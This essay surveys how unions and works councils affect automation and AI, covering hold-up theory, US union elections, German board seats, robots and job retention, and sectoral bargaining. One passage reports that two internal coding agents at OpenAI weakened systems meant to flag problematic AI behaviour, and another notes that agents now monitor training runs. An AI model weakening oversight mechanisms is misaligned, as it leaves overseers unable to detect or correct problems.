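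OpenAI's figures from November 2026 show how quickly this might happen. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the agents' abilities may have grown faster or slower than these figures suggest.

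OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many researchers would rather lose two in five colleagues than their agents. A manager facing a walkout might also weigh the loss of staff against the value of the agents.

For now, a large walkout would stop most of the work. Research tasks depend on one another, so an agent that fails at one step can hold up the rest. The table shows the chance that a five-step project finishes without human help, if each step succeeds or fails independently.

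| Success rate for each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 23% (March 2026) | 0.06% |
| 46% (October 2026) | 2% |
| 79% | 31% |
| 95% | 77% |

The success rate for single steps doubled between March and October, but the chance of finishing the project stayed close to zero. If the single-step success rate keeps rising, staff could keep most of their leverage for some time and then lose it quickly. They would get little warning if they judged their leverage by whether the company could manage without them today.

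Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such a day is further off than influential forecasts suggest. One estimate, based on benchmark scores, is that AI can complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times the length Naam finds in OpenAI's internal data, which implies that the company's agents are that reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI could replace its researchers this winter. It is weaker evidence about what the company could do by 2028, when it hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

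People also still make the main decisions. In September OpenAI wrote that humans set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once. If agents take over everything else, the few people doing the rest could become as hard to replace as crane operators at a port. But a small group is easier to satisfy with money. Paying 50 indispensable researchers $10 million a year each would cost $500 million, which the largest AI companies could afford.

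Another reply is that AI systems could refuse in place of employees. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build safeguards into AI so that it will not help a small group take power illegally. Such safeguards could outlast any individual employee, but managers could retrain the model to refuse less often. Employees who object can also resign and tell a regulator or a newspaper, and a company has much less control over that.

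Companies also can't rely on the agents to leave safeguards alone. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened systems meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The company has been putting more people on such problems. By its own count, its work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, partly because staff moved from other teams.

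But agents are already taking over some of the work in which people might notice trouble. Of the tasks for which OpenAI published success rates, agents did best at monitoring training runs for problems, completing 79 percent of these tasks unaided. An engineer who watches a training run may see something alarming and tell colleagues or report it under SB 53. If an agent watches instead, the company decides what it looks for and who receives its reports.

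## What studies of many workplaces show about unions and automation

Most employers introduce new machines and software without strikes, lawsuits or staff revolts, which attract attention partly because they are rare. Economists have compared thousands of ordinary workplaces to find out how unions and works councils usually affect technology. American companies tend to invent less after workers vote to unionize. European workplaces with employee representatives use about as much new technology as others, and German works councils help staff keep their jobs when employers introduce robots.

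### Why a firm might refuse to invest

The main theory of how unions slow technology is hold-up, the risk that workers will demand a share of the returns once the firm has spent money it can't get back. The economist Paul Grout published the standard model in 1984. In a simple version, a machine costs *I* and brings in *R*, and the workers can bargain for a share *b* of what it brings in. The firm invests only if

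(1 − *b*)*R* ≥ *I*.

If the machine costs $100,000 and brings in $150,000, and the workers can get 40 percent of that revenue, the firm would keep $90,000. It would lose $10,000, so it wouldn't buy the machine. The machine would have to bring in about $167,000 before the firm would buy it.

The workers lose as well, because there is no gain for them to take 40 percent of. Both sides do better if they agree on a fixed payment first. If the firm promises the workers $30,000 and they promise not to ask for more, the firm makes a profit of $20,000. Any payment below $50,000 would leave the firm better off, provided the deal lasts until the machine has paid for itself. The West Coast dockworkers' 1960 fund was a payment of this kind.

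*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) explains that the danger of hold-up also depends on whether the firm can undo the purchase. If it could resell the machine for $80,000, the workers could bargain over only the other $70,000. They would get $28,000 and the firm would keep $122,000, so it would invest. By this logic, hold-up should matter less for AI software that a company rents by the month than for a container crane. It could still matter to a company that has spent a year rebuilding its systems around the software.

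The prediction can even reverse if workers help choose the investment. In the first example, they would vote for the machine because they would get $60,000 from it without paying for it. They might also vote for a machine that brought in only $90,000, because they would still get $36,000, even though the company would lose money.

Hold-up is an unreliable way to slow risky technology because it stops projects for being unprofitable, whether or not they are dangerous. If the workers' share were 40 percent, the firm would turn down a harmless machine that brings in $150,000 and buy a dangerous one that brings in $200,000.

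### Close union votes in the United States

Comparing unionized companies with non-union ones can mislead, because workers may be more likely to unionize at companies already in trouble. Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017), in *Do Unions Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by comparing companies where a union barely won an election with companies where it barely lost. Luck decides many close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

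One study covered 8,809 union elections held between 1980 and 2002. Three years after the vote, a narrow union win had reduced a company's patents by 8.7 percent and the citations each patent received by 12.5 percent. Companies had cut their research spending, and some of their most innovative inventors had left. The effect was not statistically significant in states with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by banning contracts that make every worker pay union fees. That fits the hold-up theory, which holds that companies invest less when they expect a union to claim part of the returns. But the inventors may have left because unions tend to narrow pay gaps, which gives the most sought-after inventors a reason to go elsewhere.

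Patents measure invention, however, and a company can deploy a lot of technology without inventing any. Bradley and colleagues also found that companies moved their research away from states where unions had won, so some of the lost patents may have been produced elsewhere. Wang and Young (2022) found that unionization shrinks workplaces and makes them more likely to close, especially in manufacturing. They suggest this happens partly because companies can avoid dealing with new unions. A union that slows a technology at one site may therefore be partly shifting it to another.

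We can also learn little from close votes about unions with solid support. In *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, Lee and Mas studied American union elections between 1961 and 1999. When they tracked share prices after union wins of all sizes, they found that the wins cost shareholders an average of at least $40,500 per unionized worker. When they compared only close wins with close losses, the cost was near zero. A union that won with 51 percent of the vote may find it hard to call a strike, so its employer has less to fear.

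### Seats on German boards

A change in German law made a natural experiment possible in 1994. Until then, workers at German stock corporations elected at least a third of the supervisory board, which appoints top managers and often has to approve large investments. Only some groups, such as family firms, were exempt. The new law dropped this rule for corporations founded after August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors.

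Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded shortly before and after the change, and accounted for general trends using a type of company the law didn't affect. Corporations with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, such as buildings and machines. The estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be much smaller, but it is very unlikely to be negative. Wages and profits were about the same. The corporations with worker directors also did more of their production in-house, and showed no sign of having bought machines to get rid of staff.

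The German result probably differs from the American ones largely because the workers had a different kind of power. Worker directors see the company's plans and vote on investments, but shareholders can outvote them. An American union mostly bargains over pay and conditions after managers have decided what to buy, which is the situation in the hold-up model. Jäger and colleagues also suggest that relations between unions and employers are more hostile in the United States. Under either explanation, the German result is evidence against the hope that a few worker directors would slow investment in AI.

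### Which workplaces use more technology

Other researchers have asked whether workplaces with a union or works council use more or less new technology. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. They also studied Italian firms with about 15 employees, because workers in Italy have the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, used German workplaces' own assessments of how well equipped they were with digital technology. Stettes, in *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, counted the digital technologies that German companies used in 2022.

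| Study | Technology | Difference where workers had representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Belloc and colleagues, Europe | Robots | 1.4 percentage points more likely to use them |
| | Data analysis tools | 3.8 points more likely |
| Belloc and colleagues, Italy | Robots | No significant difference |
| | Advanced digital tools | 6 points more likely to acquire them |
| Genz and colleagues, Germany | Digital equipment, self-rated out of 10 | 0.3 lower (5.8 against 6.1) |
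| Stettes, Germany | Number of digital technologies | No significant difference |

These differences are small and depend a lot on how researchers adjust for workplace size. Large workplaces are more likely to have both robots and a works council. In the European survey, the gap in robot use was 7 percentage points among workplaces in the same country and industry, but it fell to 1.4 points after Belloc and colleagues adjusted for size, age and other features. The Italian results also change with the statistical method.

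The German ratings have a different weakness, because managers compared their workplace with others in the same industry, and a manager with ambitious rivals might give a low rating to good equipment. Genz and colleagues don't claim that works councils caused the gap. They found the opposite pattern in workplaces with many physically demanding jobs, where councils were associated with better equipment. Staff there may welcome machines that take over heavy physical work.

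Representatives could also lead employers to adopt technology by making labor so expensive or inflexible that employers prefer machines. Belloc and colleagues found little evidence of this. Past strikes did not explain the link between representation and technology, and Italian firms with representatives trained more people without employing fewer. Patents show a similar contrast between Italy and the United States. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) reports that unionized Italian firms are more likely to file patents, though this is only a correlation.

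All these studies may understate how hard unions have resisted machines, because the most stubborn unions tend to disappear. Freeman and Medoff (1983), in *Trade Unions and Productivity*, give the example of the American Window-Glass Workers, who tried to keep out the glassmaking machines that employers introduced in 1908. The union disbanded in 1928, so a later survey of glass factories would have found no union opposition.

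### Who keeps their job when robots arrive

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, used social security records to follow workers at German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and compared plants with and without works councils. In plants with councils, the arrival of robots raised the share of production workers who stayed by about 4 percentage points. Older workers and those in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 percent more than they would have without a council, mostly because the council prevented pay cuts.

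The councils did not reduce the number of robots, but their plants bought better ones, and productivity rose faster afterward. Findeisen and colleagues argue that a council makes it more expensive to replace people, so a robot that is only slightly cheaper than a worker is no longer worth buying. These plants also trained more of their staff. The share of workers in training was about 5 percentage points higher than in plants without councils before the robots came, and about 15 points higher during the installation.

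The councils improved retention only where employers could easily hire replacements. Where labor was scarce, plants without councils kept their workers too. Strikes work best where labor is scarce, so legal rights may be most valuable to workers with little other leverage, such as call center agents competing with software.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) examined German regions from 1994 to 2014. Robots eliminated manufacturing jobs mainly where unions were weaker, and new service jobs made up for the losses nationally. Existing staff often moved to new tasks at the same plant. Some of this protection disadvantaged young people, who found fewer factory jobs open to them.

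Huetsch found something similar in American local labor markets since 1980. Where more of the workers exposed to automation were in unions, young workers fared worse relative to older ones, and total employment fell faster. When layoffs are expensive, firms shrink by hiring fewer people, and they may start before they install the machines. New York's newspapers did this openly under their 1974 deal with the printers.

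### Unions and investment in AI

*Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, examines AI itself, using data on American public companies. It measures investment in AI through the people a company employs, so the results apply more to companies that build up AI expertise than to those that just buy a chatbot. Unionized companies invested more cautiously, especially where employees felt insecure and AI threatened to disrupt more of the work. But their AI investments added more to the company's value, particularly where staff were involved in decisions and satisfied with their job security.

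The researchers think unions make managers examine AI projects more carefully. Hold-up, in which workers claim part of the return after the company has invested, could also explain the caution. It probably doesn't explain the higher value, because it would make each project worth less to shareholders, and Park and colleagues found the reverse. Suppose a company can choose from two AI projects that cost $100,000 each, one bringing in $150,000 and the other $200,000. Without a union, it does both and gains an average of $75,000 per project. If workers can take 40 percent of the revenue, it does only the better project and gains $20,000. Companies on good terms with their unions may also just be better managed.

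### No measure of harm to the public

All this research measures inventions, investment, jobs, pay or company value, rather than how many patients software misdiagnosed or how many readers it misinformed. Even *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026), which uses data on 24.5 million workers in 15 countries, is about how unions change the effects of robots on workers. *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2014) comes closer because it examines how a union victory affects the enforcement of safety laws, but those laws protect employees rather than the public.

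Such a study would be hard to do for rare harms. Suppose AI tools seriously injured one hospital patient in 10,000, and a strong union clause cut that rate by a fifth. Researchers would need about 3.5 million hospital stays with the clause, and as many without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. False alarms and published errors are more common, so researchers could study them using far less data. Until someone does such a study, the belief that organized workers make AI safer for the public rests on individual cases such as Politico's.

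### How many workers have a say

A union clause, however effective, has no effect in a workplace without a union. Allwork.Space, citing Axios, reports that 11.2 percent of American workers are unionized. Membership peaked at just over 28 percent in 1954. Membership rates are lower in private companies than in government, and Bradley and colleagues note that scientists and engineers in the private sector rarely join unions. The people who design AI systems are therefore among the least likely to have a union contract that limits those systems.

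German works councils reach more people, though mostly in large workplaces. About 40 percent of the workforce has one. In 2015 the figure was 89 percent in plants with more than 500 employees and 9 percent in those with 50 or fewer, according to Findeisen and colleagues.

Few American workers have a contract that mentions AI. The NewsGuild counts 85 to 90 such contracts among its own. Those for the Hollywood writers and actors, the Kaiser alliance and the East Coast container workers cover about 257,500 people in total, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs. Many smaller contracts also have AI terms, but even if the true number of workers covered were ten times as high, it would be under 2 percent.

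Unions can extend these terms by copying one another's agreements. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* recommends broad agreements that other unions can use as a model. One of its case studies, on the Italian union SLC-CGIL, concludes that unions may not be able to stop AI tools but can help govern them.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

Some American think tanks want a faster way to reach workers who have no union. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argued that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and that sectoral bargaining can help. Under sectoral bargaining, one agreement sets terms for a whole industry, usually including companies whose staff have no union. The Economic Policy Institute also supports the PRO Act, a bill that would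 make it easier to form a union but still leave most organizing to individual workplaces.

An industry-wide rule makes it harder for competitors to undercut a careful employer. If every publisher had to pay someone to check AI-written reports, for example, they could all raise their prices, as airlines can when they all must fly with two pilots.

Customers would then pay for the check even where it does little good. A rule that suits a national hospital chain may also be too expensive for a rural clinic, and big companies might welcome a rule that burdens smaller rivals. Foreign companies might not have to follow such rules. Negotiators could also bargain away terms that matter to workers who never joined a union.

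Sectoral bargaining might also speed up automation. Belloc and colleagues found that the link between employee representatives and new technology was stronger in countries where wage-setting was highly centralized. The hold-up model may explain this. If an industry agreement fixes pay in advance, workers at one company have less chance to demand a share of the returns from a new machine, so the company can buy it with less risk. People who want to slow the adoption of AI would need a sectoral agreement that covers how companies use the technology as well as pay.

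### Unions that gain from AI

Some unions have good reason to want more AI. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build AI data centers, and they get paid whether or not the models that run there turn out to be safe. If a project employs 1,000 construction workers for two years, a one-year pause would put all of them out of that work immediately, while any jobs the AI later eliminates would mostly belong to members of other unions.

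These workers could in principle do a lot to slow AI, since a company can't train a model in a data center without power or cooling. But they would give up their own wages to protect other people. Large American construction projects also often have project labor agreements, which typically ban strikes until the work is finished. A construction union is more likely to use its leverage to make sure its own members build the data center.
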